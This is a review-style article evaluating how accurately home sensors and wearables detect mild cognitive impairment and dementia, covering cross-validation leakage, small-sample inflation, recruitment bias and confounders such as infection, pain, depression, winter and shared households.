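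In Japan, Nakaoku and colleagues (2021) metered appliances for a year in the homes of 78 people, 23 of whom had cognitive impairment, and compared models with and without the electricity data. Yamasaki and Kumagai report that the model without these data had a sensitivity of 30%, a specificity of 95% and an accuracy of 76%. Adding data on the air conditioner, microwave and induction hob raised these to 48%, 96% and 82%. A system that flagged nobody would have had an accuracy of 71%, because 55 of the 78 people had no impairment. With the electricity data, the model identified 11 of the 23 people with impairment instead of 7 and gave 2 false alarms instead of 3, but it still missed more than half of those affected.

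Narasimhan and colleagues note that Akl and colleagues treated sliding windows as separate data points. If a new window starts each week, a 172-week record contains 149 overlapping windows of 24 weeks. The models were thus scored on far more windows than there were people, only 18 of whom had MCI. Neighbouring windows from one person are almost identical, so using some for training and others for testing can inflate the score.

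In 2016 Akl and colleagues tried a different method on 85 people, 26 of whom had MCI. They grouped people by their patterns of activity in the home and checked whether the groups matched the diagnoses. Their reported F0.5 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value but gives more weight to positive predictive value, was 0.86 for MCI overall and 0.96 for the form that mainly spares memory. This form also stood out most clearly in the Oregon walking data. This is an awkward result for detecting Alzheimer's disease, which usually affects memory first.

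### The October 2025 smart-home study

*Deep learning for early detection of mild cognitive impairment* reports results for 137 people living in the community, 61 of them with MCI. That is more than three times as many people with MCI as Akl and colleagues had in 2015. Some homes had several residents, whereas Wu and colleagues and the Singapore team studied only people living alone. The researchers pretrained a temporal convolutional network, a deep network that looks for patterns over time, on a larger dataset, then fed it 34 markers computed over 30 days.

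The network had an accuracy of 85%, a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 92%.

| | MCI | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Network classified as MCI | 47 | 6 |
| Network classified as healthy | 14 | 70 |
| Total | 61 | 76 |

The researchers also report a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.71. This measure uses all four cells of the table, and 0 means no better than chance while 1 means no errors. Even if the testing was sound, groups of this size leave considerable uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 86% for sensitivity and from about 84% to 96% for specificity. At 65% sensitivity, the network would miss about a third of people with MCI.

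Among the simpler models, logistic regression was only marginally better than random guessing, and a decision tree was worse. The 34 markers therefore did not separate the groups when combined in simple ways, which fits the weak differences that Rawtaer and colleagues found in Singapore. The network may have succeeded because it could use the order of events.

But the network could also have learned to recognise individual people or homes. A household has a characteristic rhythm, and a model that has learned the rhythm of a home labelled "MCI" could correctly classify other days from that home without having learned anything general about MCI. This would not help it classify people whose data it was not trained on. The 85% is therefore impressive if the researchers kept each participant's data entirely in either the training set or the test set, but much less so otherwise. They do not describe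 the split in their abstract.

### What the 2026 review covers

In April 2026, Matias and colleagues published a systematic review of 30 studies, selected from 1,608 records dated January 2014 to July 2024. The median study had 87 participants. In the 19 studies that classified people, the median accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value were all between 80% and 90%, and the median AUC was about 0.785. These medians come from different sets of studies because each team chose which measures to report. For example, 13 of the 19 studies reported accuracy and nine reported positive predictive value.

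The figures provide little evidence about the accuracy of sensors fixed in the home. Only one of the 30 studies used smart-home sensors. It had 17 participants and tested for correlations between sensor data and cognitive status, so it did not contribute to the accuracy figures. Of the studies that did, the one closest to passive home monitoring used a bed sensor with 59 people. Accelerometers, usually worn on the wrist, were the most common device. None of the home studies by Akl, Rawtaer, Wu or their colleagues is among the 30.

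Many of the studies did not monitor daily life either. Twelve collected their data in laboratories, including ten of the 19 that produced the accuracy figures. Matias and colleagues included studies whose technology might one day work passively, even if participants had to perform a task. Some participants wore a headband that recorded brain activity, and others had their eye movements tracked. Data collection lasted from two minutes to six months, most commonly one week. A short walk under observation gives cleaner data than months of ordinary life with visitors, illness and flat batteries, so laboratory results are a poor guide to accuracy at home.

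The review also gives reasons to doubt the averages, even for wearables. Every performance figure came from cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly train a model on part of a dataset and score it on the rest, rather than from testing a finished model on people from another study. Matias and colleagues rated each study's quality on a standard scale, and nearly half of the studies scored zero for comparability, which covers whether researchers accounted for other differences between the groups, such as age. They rated twenty-two as case-control studies, which start from people whose condition is already known. These tend to compare clear cases with clearly healthy people and leave out the uncertain cases that doctors most need help with.

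The reference standards also varied. Seventeen studies used a diagnosis or stage of disease, nine used cognitive test scores and four used biological markers. Researchers did not consistently confirm diagnoses of Alzheimer's disease with evidence of amyloid in the brain. A high accuracy score might therefore mean agreement with a specialist's full assessment, a patient's medical history or a brief memory test. Matias and colleagues conclude that passive technologies show promise for triage, but their evidence supports this mainly for wearables and short tasks, and only as a reason to test them further.

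### Predicting who will decline

All of these classification results concern people whose condition researchers already knew. A model that can tell the groups apart may have learned the consequences of impairment, such as going out less, which would not necessarily help it identify a healthy person who will develop MCI in three years. To test that, researchers have to monitor healthy people and see who develops MCI. Only three of the 30 studies in the 2026 review followed participants up, for between one and three years.

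Alberdi, Weakley and colleagues (2018), in *Smart home-based prediction of multi-domain symptoms related to Alzheimer's Disease*, came closer to testing prediction over time. They monitored 29 older adults, six with MCI and ten at risk, for more than two years on average. Software turned the sensor events into activities such as sleeping, cooking and going out, and every six months the participants took tests of cognition, mobility and mood. The researchers compared each model with an equivalent one trained on random numbers, a useful precaution with so few people.

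The models predicted most of the test scores moderately well, but were much worse at predicting whether a score would change. The AUCs for distinguishing improvement from decline between consecutive assessments ranged from 0.36 to 0.60 for the cognitive tests, and none was significantly better than the random models. For the total score on the main cognitive battery, all three models did worse than chance.

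A model can link people's activity levels to their test scores without detecting any decline, because both differ a great deal between people and tend to stay fairly stable in each person. Changes over six months are small compared with these differences. Alberdi and colleagues point out that some of the changes they were trying to predict may have been noise, because test scores vary from one sitting to the next.

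The models did better when they looked only for changes too large to be ordinary variation in test scores. One model detected such changes in delayed memory, the ability to recall something after a pause, with an AUC of 0.69 and a sensitivity of 80%. But its F-score, which balances sensitivity against positive predictive value, was only 0.11. These figures imply a positive predictive value of about 6%, or around 16 false alarms for every correct one. Large changes in memory were rare in this group.

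In the study by Alberdi and colleagues, all the algorithms could build statistically significant models for large changes in the Arm Curl, a test of arm strength, but this was not true for the cognitive tests. Yamasaki and Kumagai write more broadly that all the algorithms could build such models. Alberdi and colleagues concluded more cautiously that accurate prediction would need data with confirmed cases of people going from healthy to impaired.

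Few home studies have such data, but the Oregon study by Dodge and colleagues does, and it linked unusually variable walking speed with later MCI. *Functional parameters indicative of mild cognitive impairment*, a review of movement studies, describes a much larger study by Buchman and colleagues (2019), which followed 1,249 people with an average age of 80 for 3.6 years. Participants wore a sensor on the lower back while they walked 10 metres, got up from a chair and stood with their eyes closed. A slower step rate and a less regular walk were associated with a higher risk of developing MCI, but walking speed and its variability were not. This result is not directly comparable with the Oregon finding, because the Oregon sensors recorded how speed varied between walks over a week. Even so, the best evidence on prediction comes from a supervised test, and ceiling sensors cannot measure the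 markers that predicted MCI in that test.

### Dementia itself

Almost all of this research concerns mild cognitive impairment (MCI). Yamasaki and Kumagai's review includes one home study that compared people with dementia to people without it, with ten people in each group. In that study, Urwyler and colleagues (2017) placed ten sensor boxes in each home to measure temperature, humidity, light, movement and acceleration for 20 consecutive days. People with dementia had significantly more disorganised daily patterns than people without it, and they also seemed to use the toilet more often during the day.

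Laboratory studies have also found clear differences. *Automated Classification of Normal Control and Early-Stage Dementia* describes a 2021 study in which people with MCI or dementia completed fewer everyday tasks than healthy older adults and took longer on them. These differences are unsurprising, because dementia by definition interferes with daily life. They show that sensors can detect the loss of everyday abilities, but not that sensors would detect it before a relative noticed.

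The largest programmes that monitor people with dementia at home mostly don't try to detect the condition. *Two-Stage Representation Learning for Analyzing Movement Behavior Dynamics* (2025) uses data from Minder, a British programme for people already diagnosed with dementia. The researchers reduced each day's movement data to 72 readings, one every 20 minutes, and trained a language model to recognise similar days. Days counted as similar if they came from the same person, fell within 30 days of each other and had the same general pattern. The method helps to show when someone's routine has shifted, and the researchers also plotted participants' cognitive test scores over time alongside the analysis. But because everyone in the data has dementia, the study cannot measure sensitivity or specificity for detecting it.

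## Would the published accuracy hold for new people in new homes?

An accuracy figure is useful to a doctor only if it also applies to people whose data the researchers did not use to build the model. Most teams have no second group of people to check this on, so they use cross-validation, in which parts of their own data, called "folds", take turns as the test set. How well this estimates accuracy for new people depends on how the researchers divide the data. In a participant-level split, all of one person's data go into the same fold. In a record-level split, the researchers shuffle individual days or weeks, so they may train the model on a person's data from March and test it on the same person's data from April.

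### Recognising the person instead of the disease

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the danger with an invented example in which a model has to detect Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person always walks at the same speed and has ten records.

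With a record-level split, the model scores 100%. When it classifies a record of 0.4, the training data contain other records of exactly 0.4, all from one healthy person, and no patient walks at that speed. The model is matching the record to a person and reusing that person's diagnosis. With a participant-level split, the slow healthy walker is missing from the training data. The only healthy person left walks at 1.0 and the patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2, so the model classifies 0.4 as Parkinson's. If the researchers hold out the faster patient instead, the model classifies 0.6 as healthy, because the one remaining patient walks at 0.2. It classifies only the fastest and slowest people correctly, which is about 50% and no better than guessing.

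Saeb and colleagues then measured the effect on real data. They used smartphone data from thirty people and a random forest to identify whether each person was sitting, standing, lying down, walking or using stairs. With a record-level split, the error was about 2% regardless of the number of people included. With a participant-level split, it was 27% with two people and fell to between 7% and 9% with all thirty. This is a mild case because identifying the person does not reveal their activity, whereas in a dementia study it usually reveals their diagnosis.

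To study diagnosis, the researchers simulated healthy people and patients, and generated ten more people to measure each model's true error. The participant-level estimate was close to the true error, but the record-level estimate was far too low. The gap was widest with few participants, because a model can easily tell a few people apart.

A review of 62 published studies that used phones or wearables to predict clinical outcomes found that 28 of them (45%) had split their data by record. The median error was 5.6% in these studies and 13% in those that split by participant. The studies addressed different problems, so the split may not account for the whole difference. Other scientists had cited both kinds about equally often, which suggests that few of them checked how the data were split.

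### The objection and the reply

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) is a debate the journal published alongside the paper. In it, Max Little, who had reviewed the paper, argued that a participant-level split can also mislead. Each person's data often form a separate cluster, so when researchers remove a person from the training data, the remaining data may contain nothing similar. The model then does worse than it would after training on a fuller sample, so in his view the participant-level score is too pessimistic. Little also pointed out that this kind of split doesn't remove other distortions. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a model that only detects age will still score well, and readers may trust the result because the researchers followed the recommended procedure.

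Gaël Varoquaux, another reviewer, thought a model's intended use should determine how it is tested. A model for diagnosing new patients needs testing on new patients, while a model for tracking a known patient needs testing on that patient's later data. He also advised against holding out one person at a time, a common practice in medical research, and recommended test sets of 10% to 20% of the data.

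Saeb and colleagues replied that a record-level split on a small group would let a model "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from nose length. They accepted that participant-level splits are not strict enough, because developers who keep adjusting a model after seeing its test scores are using the test data indirectly, even if the model never trains on them. They proposed isolating the test data from the start or running a preregistered replication.

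For diagnosis, Saeb and colleagues have the stronger argument. A new patient's data will also be missing from the training set, so the loss of accuracy that Little describes would affect that patient too. The loss shrinks as researchers recruit more people. Little's point about age still stands, and it applies directly to the Oregon models with an AUC of 0.97, whose strongest predictors included age.

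Even splitting the data by participant may not show whether a model works in new homes. When a couple share a home, the motion detectors record both of them. If the husband is in the training data and the wife in the test data, the model is tested on a home it was trained on. Studies that include such couples, as the October 2025 smart-home study may have done, need to put everyone from the same household in the same set.

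### The Singapore result

Subagdja and colleagues presented results from SINEW (Sensors IN-home for Elder Wellbeing), a project in Singapore, at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. They had data from 117 people living alone and kept the 81 whose cognitive status they knew. Averaging the days into weeks gave 10,033 records, or about 124 per person. The network that ignores missing values classified 85% of the weeks correctly and had an F1 score of 0.85, averaged over the MCI and healthy classes. Calling every week healthy would have been right about 62% of the time, based on the 3,487 MCI weeks and 5,585 healthy weeks that the researchers report. They do not account for the other 961 weeks.

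Subagdja and colleagues describe dividing the data into ten folds with a similar mix of MCI and healthy cases in each, but they do not mention keeping each person's weeks in the same fold. If they shuffled the weeks across folds, a typical participant had about 112 weeks in the training data and 12 in the test data, so the network could have done well by matching each test week to the same person's other weeks.

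The small spread in the reported scores makes a record-level split more likely. The researchers report an accuracy of 0.85 ± 0.01. If the ± is a standard deviation across folds, chance alone would produce about that much variation with 1,000 independent weeks in each fold, since √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 1,000) is 0.011. With a participant-level split, each fold would contain only about eight people, and one person whose weeks the network mostly got wrong could lower a fold's score by about ten percentage points. The scores should then have varied far more, unless the errors were spread almost evenly across all 81 people.

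Most models also scored higher on weekly averages than on monthly ones, although the weekly records had more gaps. Subagdja and colleagues suggest that the models benefited from having more records and more specific ones. But the weekly data also contain nearly four times as many records of each person, which would make individuals easier for the models to recognise.

In the weekly data, 83% of the values for steps and heart rate were missing, along with 76% for sleep and 48% for missed medication. Only 13% of the room-movement values were missing, so the network had to rely heavily on how often people entered the living room, kitchen and bedroom. These counts depend on the layout of the flat as well as the resident.

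The researchers also translated the network into rules that a clinician could read. Two of the eight published rules are almost the same, but one indicates MCI and the other normal cognition. The values are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Trips to living room | Trips to kitchen | Trips to bedroom | Missed medication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for MCI | 0.1–0.2 | 0 | 0.1–0.3 | No condition |
| Rule for normal cognition | 0.1–0.2 | 0 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.5 |

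Anyone who meets the rule for normal cognition also meets the rule for MCI. The MCI rule allows a slightly wider range for the bedroom, and the only other difference is that the normal rule requires a moderate amount of missed medication, which is not an obvious sign of health. When the medication reading is missing, the rules overlap almost completely. Narrow, overlapping rules like these would be expected if the network had memorised particular households, but they could also arise if people with and without MCI move around their homes in much the same way. The rules would not help a clinician much in either case.

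Subagdja and colleagues tested the network on one person whose data they had removed from training, a participant with five years of records who had moved between normal cognition and MCI. The daily scores fluctuated, but they peaked near the assessment that found MCI and fell towards the end of the period, which the researchers interpreted as a possible return to normal. This is the right kind of test, but one person is too few to estimate accuracy.

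The score of 0.85 does not show whether the system would work well or poorly for a new person. The researchers could find out by repeating the analysis with all of each person's weeks in the same fold, and the project now plans to do this. In the SINEW protocol, *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Early Cognitive Decline*, Moon, Abdul Jabbar and colleagues (2026) write that cross-validation "must avoid leakage". They will replace the generic ten folds with participant-level ones and use independent test sets. They had enrolled 138 of a planned 200 people by June 2025, will continue enrolling until March 2030 and have not begun the full analysis.

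Moon and colleagues suggest using data from the later years as an external validation set. But participants stay in the study for up to six years, so many of the later data may come from the same people in the same homes. Testing on these data would show whether the predictions hold up over time, but not whether they work for new people in new homes.

Teh (2026) and three co-authors, two of whom also worked on the AAAI paper, reported more modest results. Their two models of movement between rooms each had an AUC of only 0.6 to 0.7. Combining them gave an accuracy of 84.2% and an F1 score of 66.7%. If that F1 score refers to MCI, between 16% and 32% of the test cases had MCI. A system that flagged nobody would then have been right 68% to 84% of the time, so 84.2% may be little or no improvement.

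### Luck and tuning in small groups

Small samples make accuracy figures unreliable even if researchers split the data properly. The confidence interval for sensitivity in the October 2025 study is wide, about 65% to 86%, because only 61 participants had MCI. If the true sensitivity were 65%, about 3% of studies this size would produce a result at least as good as the network's by chance. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so halving it would take about 240 people with MCI. The interval accounts only for chance in who took part, not for the bias that a record-level split or recruiting unusual people would introduce.

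Measured accuracy varies more when a study tests fewer people. *Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality* (Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues, 2021) cites a study that used brain scans to detect depression and drew test sets of different sizes. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 79% with 100 people, and from 35% to 95% with 20. A team that happens to get 95% will find it much easier to publish than a team that gets 35%.

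Developers can also get a lucky result by trying many versions of a model. Suppose a model guesses at random on a test set of 20 people, half of them with MCI. It has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. If the developers try 50 versions, each guessing independently, the chance that at least one reaches 75% accuracy is about 65%. Real versions resemble one another, so the true chance is lower, but each choice of markers, time window or alert threshold is another attempt. Choosing markers with the whole dataset before cross-validation also inflates the measured accuracy, because the test data have already influenced the model.

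Having many markers makes this worse. If each of the 34 markers in the October 2025 study could only be low or high, there would be about 17 billion combinations, but the study had 137 people. Far fewer combinations occur in practice because markers tend to rise and fall together, but most of those will still be missing from the data. Berisha and colleagues call these gaps blind spots. Two models can do equally well on the people in a study and disagree about a new person who falls into a blind spot, and the developers have no way of knowing which is right.

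Berisha and colleagues found signs of such inflation in research that uses speech to detect cognitive impairment. Across 51 published models, reported accuracy was lower in studies with more people, even though more training data generally improves a model. In a follow-up, Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2022) analysed 59 models from a pool of 77 studies in *Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?* Accuracy fell by 0.04 for each unit increase in the logarithm of the sample size. If this is the natural logarithm, their equation predicts an accuracy of about 86% for detecting Alzheimer's disease in a study of 50 people and 77% in a study of 500.

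The researchers attribute the higher accuracy in smaller studies to publication bias and overfitting, which means tailoring a model too closely to the data at hand. Larger studies may also recruit a more varied mix of people, which would lower accuracy even without bias or overfitting. Either way, the figures from the smallest studies are too high to predict accuracy in wider use. Nobody seems to have carried out the same analysis for home sensors, but those studies also measure many markers in few diagnosed people.

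Different teams reusing the same data can also inflate scores, since each team learns from what worked for the others. *In-Home Monitoring Technology for Aging in Place*, a scoping review, describes several models of cognitive decline that rely on public data from ORCATECH in Oregon and CASAS, a smart-home project at Washington State University. Agreement between such studies is weaker evidence than agreement between studies that each recruited their own participants.

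Berisha and colleagues recommend choosing a few markers in advance, based on what is known about the disease, and dropping any that vary a lot from day to day in people whose health has not changed. They also suggest that developers consider replacing passive recording with tasks that push people to their limits. In early amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerves that control movement, everyday speech can sound normal when a demanding speech test already shows slowing. This recommendation is awkward for home monitoring because its main attraction is that nobody has to do a test.

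### Who takes part

Even a perfect train-test split shows only how well a model works on people like the participants. Moon and colleagues note that earlier home studies mostly recruited white, urban, educated people who were open to technology, and that most were limited to people living alone. For example, all 32 participants in *Evaluating changes in gait and activity associated with cognitive impairment* lived alone. Studying people who live alone keeps other people's movements out of the data, but many people a doctor would want to assess live with a partner. SINEW now plans to include shared homes by tracking a wristband or tag that the participant wears.

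SINEW excludes people with psychiatric disorders, and people whose frailty, stroke or Parkinson's disease limits basic activities such as washing. It also excludes anyone unwilling to use a wearable or have sensors in designated parts of the home. Participants in the AAAI study had to give written consent in English or Mandarin, which leaves out older Singaporeans who read only Malay or Tamil. These rules are reasonable for a first study, but illnesses that can be mistaken for dementia are common among patients referred for assessment, so specificity is likely to be lower in a memory clinic than in the study.

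Studies lose more participants later. Subagdja and colleagues left out 36 of their 117 participants, nearly a third, because there was no assessment to label their records. If people miss assessments because they are unwell, the remaining sample is healthier than the original. SINEW also withdraws participants who receive a diagnosis of dementia, so its data can be used to test how well a system detects the step from normal cognition to MCI but will include little on dementia itself.

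Leaving people with dementia out of a study lowers the measured accuracy, because they are the easiest cases to detect. Comparing people who have a firm diagnosis with people who are clearly well raises it, and most studies in the 2026 systematic review did this. Recruiting the two groups in different places is also a risk. If the people with MCI come from a hospital clinic and the healthy ones from a social club, a model may learn to distinguish patients from club members rather than to detect MCI. Researchers can reduce this risk by using a participant's live-in partner as the healthy comparison, since the two share a home and much of their daily routine.

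Some studies avoid differences between homes by recording everyone in the same one. *TraMiner* analysed the walking paths of 153 people with and without cognitive impairment, all recorded in the same two-storey test apartment at Washington State University, so no model could succeed by recognising a person's home. But the apartment had 51 motion sensors and 16 door sensors, and the results do not show whether a model would work with a different floor plan or with the handful of sensors that most projects install.

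### Tests on another study's participants

The strictest check is external validation, in which researchers test a finished model, unchanged, on people from another study, place or time. No published study appears to have done this with an in-home system for detecting MCI or dementia. The DomusFM model was tested on homes from datasets it had not seen, but only for tasks such as recognising activities.

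The nearest candidate for external validation is a Swiss study, *Eigenbehaviour as an Indicator of Cognitive Abilities* (2021), which related motion-sensor data to scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination. It used data from two groups of participants, one monitored for up to a year and the other for four weeks, and shortened the longer records so that the groups matched in timing and number of days. This makes the groups comparable, but external validation would mean building a model on one group and testing it on the other. Outsiders cannot easily do this because Swiss data regulations prevent the researchers from publishing the data.

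Other kinds of model can be validated externally. In *Development and External Validation of a Machine Learning Model*, Kannenieks, Priede and colleagues (2026) built a model on a large American dataset of clinical and cognitive assessments and compared its output with doctors' diagnoses in a group of Latvian patients. Clinics in different countries record similar information, whereas home-monitoring projects use different sensors, put them in different rooms and calculate different markers. A model that needs a weekly walking speed from four ceiling sensors cannot run in a home without them.

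The CART initiative has removed part of this obstacle, because all its sites use the same sensors. It could be tested with a method that Varoquaux and his colleagues used on brain scans from several hospitals. They trained the model on all the sites but one, tested it on the site left out, and repeated this for each site. Doing the same with CART would show whether a model built in some places works in another. It would not be an independent replication, because one programme would have chosen the sensors, the markers and the diagnostic criteria.

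## What else could explain a change in behaviour at home?

Suppose sensors in the home of an 80-year-old woman who lives alone show that, over two months, she has started getting up more often at night and going out three times a week instead of six. Researchers have reported both changes in people with MCI, but many other things could cause them. Even a model that worked for new people in new homes would mislead her doctor if it could not distinguish MCI from these other causes.

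The table lists the main candidates. Some of the clues come from the studies discussed below, and others are only reasonable expectations.

| Possible cause | How it usually starts and ends | What in the data might point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia | Slowly, over months or years; lasting | Gradual loss of routine, more variable walking |
| Depression | Over weeks; can lift | Less activity, mainly in the morning |
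| Pain | Over days; flare-ups pass | Nights in an armchair, slow trips to the toilet |
| Frailty | Over months or years; sometimes improves | Slow walking whatever the state of cognition |
| Infection | Over days; clears with treatment | Faster heartbeat, irregular breathing at night |
| Delirium | Within hours or days; comes and goes | Several markers worsen together |
| New medication | Soon after the first dose | Start date matches the prescription |
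| Bereavement | Overnight, on a known date | Half the movement in a couple's home disappears |
| Winter | Gradually; reverses in spring | The same change a year earlier |
| Visitor | Overnight; ends on departure | Sensors in separate rooms fire together |
| Pet | Overnight; lasting | Movement while the resident is out |
| Failing sensor | Suddenly or on and off | One sensor changes and the rest do not |

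Speed of onset is the most useful clue, and home sensors are good at measuring it. Lyons and colleagues point out that occasional clinic visits make it hard to tell an abrupt loss of function from a slow one. But speed doesn't settle the woman's case. Most infections would have cleared within her two months, and Alzheimer's disease usually progresses more slowly, but depression, a painful hip or the approach of winter would all fit.

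### Illnesses that begin within days

Urinary tract infections make people get up at night. *Digital remote monitoring for screening and early detection of urinary tract infections* (Capstick, Palermo and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to detect them in 117 people with dementia. Bathroom visits and breathing at night contributed most to its predictions, and night waking also raised the risk score. Rama and colleagues list more bathroom use and more broken sleep among the signs of MCI, so a system with only motion detectors could easily confuse an infection with MCI. A bed mat helps because it also records heart rate and breathing.

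The model had a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 71% in people it had not been trained on. These rose to 75% and 88% when the researchers counted only the days that the model rated as high or low risk. But in a later two-month period, about 69% of days fell into the uncertain middle group.

Heart failure can cause similar changes. Saner, Schütz and colleagues (2020), in *Potential of Ambient Sensor Systems for Early Detection of Health Problems*, monitored 24 Swiss people with an average age of 89 for one to two years. When heart failure worsened, people moved less, slept badly, and had faster heart and breathing rates. One 97-year-old man with heart failure and blood clots in his lungs moved about less, took longer to get from room to room and became restless in bed. From the motion detector data alone, this could have been mistaken for cognitive decline. Besides falls, which affected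 13 participants, the group had 17 episodes of acute illness, so such causes are not rare in very old people.

The man's case also shows how medication can affect the data. After his doctor prescribed a beta-blocker and a diuretic, his heart rate fell and his breathing slowed slightly. Sensors do not record prescriptions, so someone has to enter the date of a new one before a system can check whether a change began with the drug.

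*Automated Smart Home Assessment to Support Pain Management* (Fritz, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) matched sensor data with nurses' weekly notes on 27 episodes of pain in 11 people living alone. The episodes lasted about eight days on average. In 18 of them the person's sleep changed, and several people spent more time in a recliner. Some went out less, walked more slowly or stopped washing.

A model trained on the dates the nurses had identified correctly classified days as painful or pain-free about 70% of the time. A standard anomaly detector, which flags unusual days without using those dates, had an accuracy of 16%. Guessing should be right about half the time on this data, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable. The comparison still illustrates the difficulty of identifying pain from unusual days, which can have many causes. Fritz and colleagues did not try to separate pain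 from depression, which often accompanies it.

### Delirium in people who already have dementia

Delirium, or sudden confusion, often results from infection, medication or dehydration. Clinicians diagnose it face to face, so it often goes unrecognised at home. In *Passive Smart Home Monitoring for Delirium-Relevant Anomaly Detection*, Mou, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in TIHM, the British dataset on 56 people with dementia or MCI, but only 13 of them had enough data.

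The researchers calculated five daily markers for each person: agitation, sleep quality, likely urinary infections, activity entropy (how unpredictably the person moved from room to room), and a warning score based on blood pressure, pulse and temperature. Two algorithms then compared each day with the person's previous ten days.

One algorithm flagged 77 of the 492 days and the other flagged 78. The totals are similar because the researchers set the thresholds so that each algorithm would flag about 15% of days. Both algorithms flagged the same day only 29 times. If they had picked days at random, this would have happened about 12 times, so they were probably detecting some of the same disturbances. But another 97 days were flagged by only one algorithm.

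Nobody had recorded when these participants were delirious, so the study cannot show how often either algorithm was right. Mou and colleagues are somewhat encouraged that the flagged days clustered and that several markers worsened together, but a bad cold or a painful fall could produce the same clusters.

A high entropy value also cannot distinguish delirium from dementia. Mou and colleagues use entropy as a sign of the disorientation that comes with delirium, but they also found that it was higher in the people with dementia than in healthy people from the American CASAS project. The two groups lived in different homes, which may explain part of the gap. A sudden rise above the person's own usual level would point towards delirium.

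### Low mood, loneliness and winter

Causes that develop slowly, such as depression, are harder to rule out because cognitive decline develops slowly too. In *A study of wrist-worn activity measurement as a potential real-world biomarker*, O'Brien, Gallagher and colleagues (2016) compared 29 older people with depression and 30 without. Over a week, the depressed group moved less during the day, especially in the morning, but about as much in the evening. They also made slower movements and did worse on tests of memory, attention and planning, so a cognitive test might not identify the cause either. The researchers excluded anyone with dementia or known cognitive impairment, so the study cannot show whether the morning pattern distinguishes depression from dementia.

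*Time Out-of-Home and Cognitive, Physical, and Emotional Wellbeing of Older Adults* (Petersen, Austin and colleagues, 2015) examined several possible causes at once in 85 people living alone in Oregon. This is the study that linked MCI with about 1.7 more hours a day at home. In the same model, a week of low mood was associated with about half an hour less outside the home, each extra point on a ten-point pain scale with seven minutes less, and each extra point on a loneliness scale from 20 to 80 with three minutes less.

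These effects add up, so someone in low mood, with pain five points worse and loneliness 20 points higher, would spend about two hours less outside, more than the difference for MCI. The real figure would be somewhat smaller, because the model accounts for the fact that nobody can spend less than zero hours outside. The study also had little chance of separating the effect of loneliness from that of MCI, because eight of the ten participants with MCI had no usable loneliness score.

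Petersen and colleagues warn that time outside can fall because of winter as well as cognitive decline. In *Do weather changes influence physical activity level among older adults?*, a study of 1,219 people, activity was about 7% lower in the colder months. A system that takes its baseline from 90 days of summer could mistake an ordinary winter for decline. Comparing each January with the previous January would avoid this, but requires more than a year of data.

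Ageing can also change the markers. *Characterizing Behavioral Activity Rhythms in Older Adults Using Actigraphy* reports that the daily rhythm of activity and rest tends to weaken both with age and in dementia, although the effect of age is weak and inconsistent.

### Frailty and walking speed

Frailty is a loss of physical reserve that leaves a person vulnerable to illness and injury. It slows walking and often accompanies MCI, so frailty might explain the slow walking that researchers have linked with MCI. Tan, Tanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Mild cognitive impairment has a direct effect on gait speed*, tested this in 421 Japanese people with an average age of 73. They timed each person with a stopwatch over six metres, assessed frailty with a questionnaire, and counted a score below 26 out of 30 on a short cognitive test as possible MCI. The average speeds at a comfortable pace, in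 metres per second, were as follows.

| | No MCI | Possible MCI |
|---|---|---|
| Not frail | 1.47 | 1.41 |
| Pre-frail | 1.39 | 1.32 |
| Frail | 1.27 | 1.23 |

People with possible MCI walked more slowly than people without MCI at every level of frailty, and the overall difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and body mass index. Frailty therefore does not explain the whole difference, which supports using walking speed as a marker. But frail people without MCI walked more slowly than people with possible MCI who were not frail, and the effect size for frailty was about twice that for possible MCI.

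MCI has a very small effect on an individual's walking speed. If speeds in people with and without MCI follow bell curves, walking speed alone would separate the two groups with an AUC of only about 0.58. Tan and colleagues measured everyone only once and acknowledge that they could not establish cause, so the "direct effect" in the title is stronger than the evidence. They suggest that the link might be stronger in everyday walking, which demands more attention than walking along a clear walkway.

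A doctor may learn even less about cognition from a fall in overall activity. *Motor and Nonmotor Measures and Declining Daily Physical Activity in Older Adults* reports that activity declined in almost every participant over four years. When the researchers analysed physical and other measures together, only movement and mobility remained associated with the decline.

### Homes with more than one person

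About 72% of older Americans live with someone else, according to *Differences in Life Space Activity Patterns Between Older Adults*, a 2023 study of people living alone and couples. Motion detectors cannot tell partners apart, so the researchers used only what the data show with certainty. If sensors in two rooms register movement at the same time, at least two people are at home, which the study calls independent life space activity. The study counts a couple as out only when both have left, so if a wife stops going to choir while her husband stays at home as usual, the recorded time out does not change.

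Household type affected the data more consistently than MCI did. In averages over four weeks, couples spent less time out and used the kitchen more than people living alone. Simultaneous room use was the only measure that clearly varied with MCI, and the direction depended on household type. It was lower in people with MCI who lived alone, perhaps because they had fewer visitors, and higher in couples with MCI, perhaps because the healthy partner had taken over the chores. The difference within couples was not statistically significant. A model trained only on people living alone could therefore interpret a couple's data the wrong way round.

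The researchers conclude that MCI can be detected in couples' homes by analysing behaviour hour by hour or tracking change over time. In the hourly analysis, couples with MCI were less likely to be out at midday and more likely to use the bathroom at night. These results are shaky. The paper gives odds ratios such as −477, but an odds ratio cannot be negative. The figures are probably logarithms of odds ratios, and values that extreme usually mean that some categories contained almost no homes from one of the groups being compared.

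The evidence on change over time comes from 103 homes with at least six months of data. Over a year, daily bedroom use shifted by about 44 minutes more in homes with MCI than in the others. This result is more plausible, but the researchers tested several measures in several ways, so chance could account for some of the findings. In 19 of the 24 couples with MCI, only one partner had it, and the sensors could not show whose behaviour had changed.

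Visitors create the same problem for a few days at a time. Fritz and colleagues identified short visits by finding sensors in separate places that fired within a hundredth of a second of each other. A large dog can also trigger a motion detector while its owner is out. The 2023 study did not account for pets, and Fritz and colleagues used data only from people without pets.

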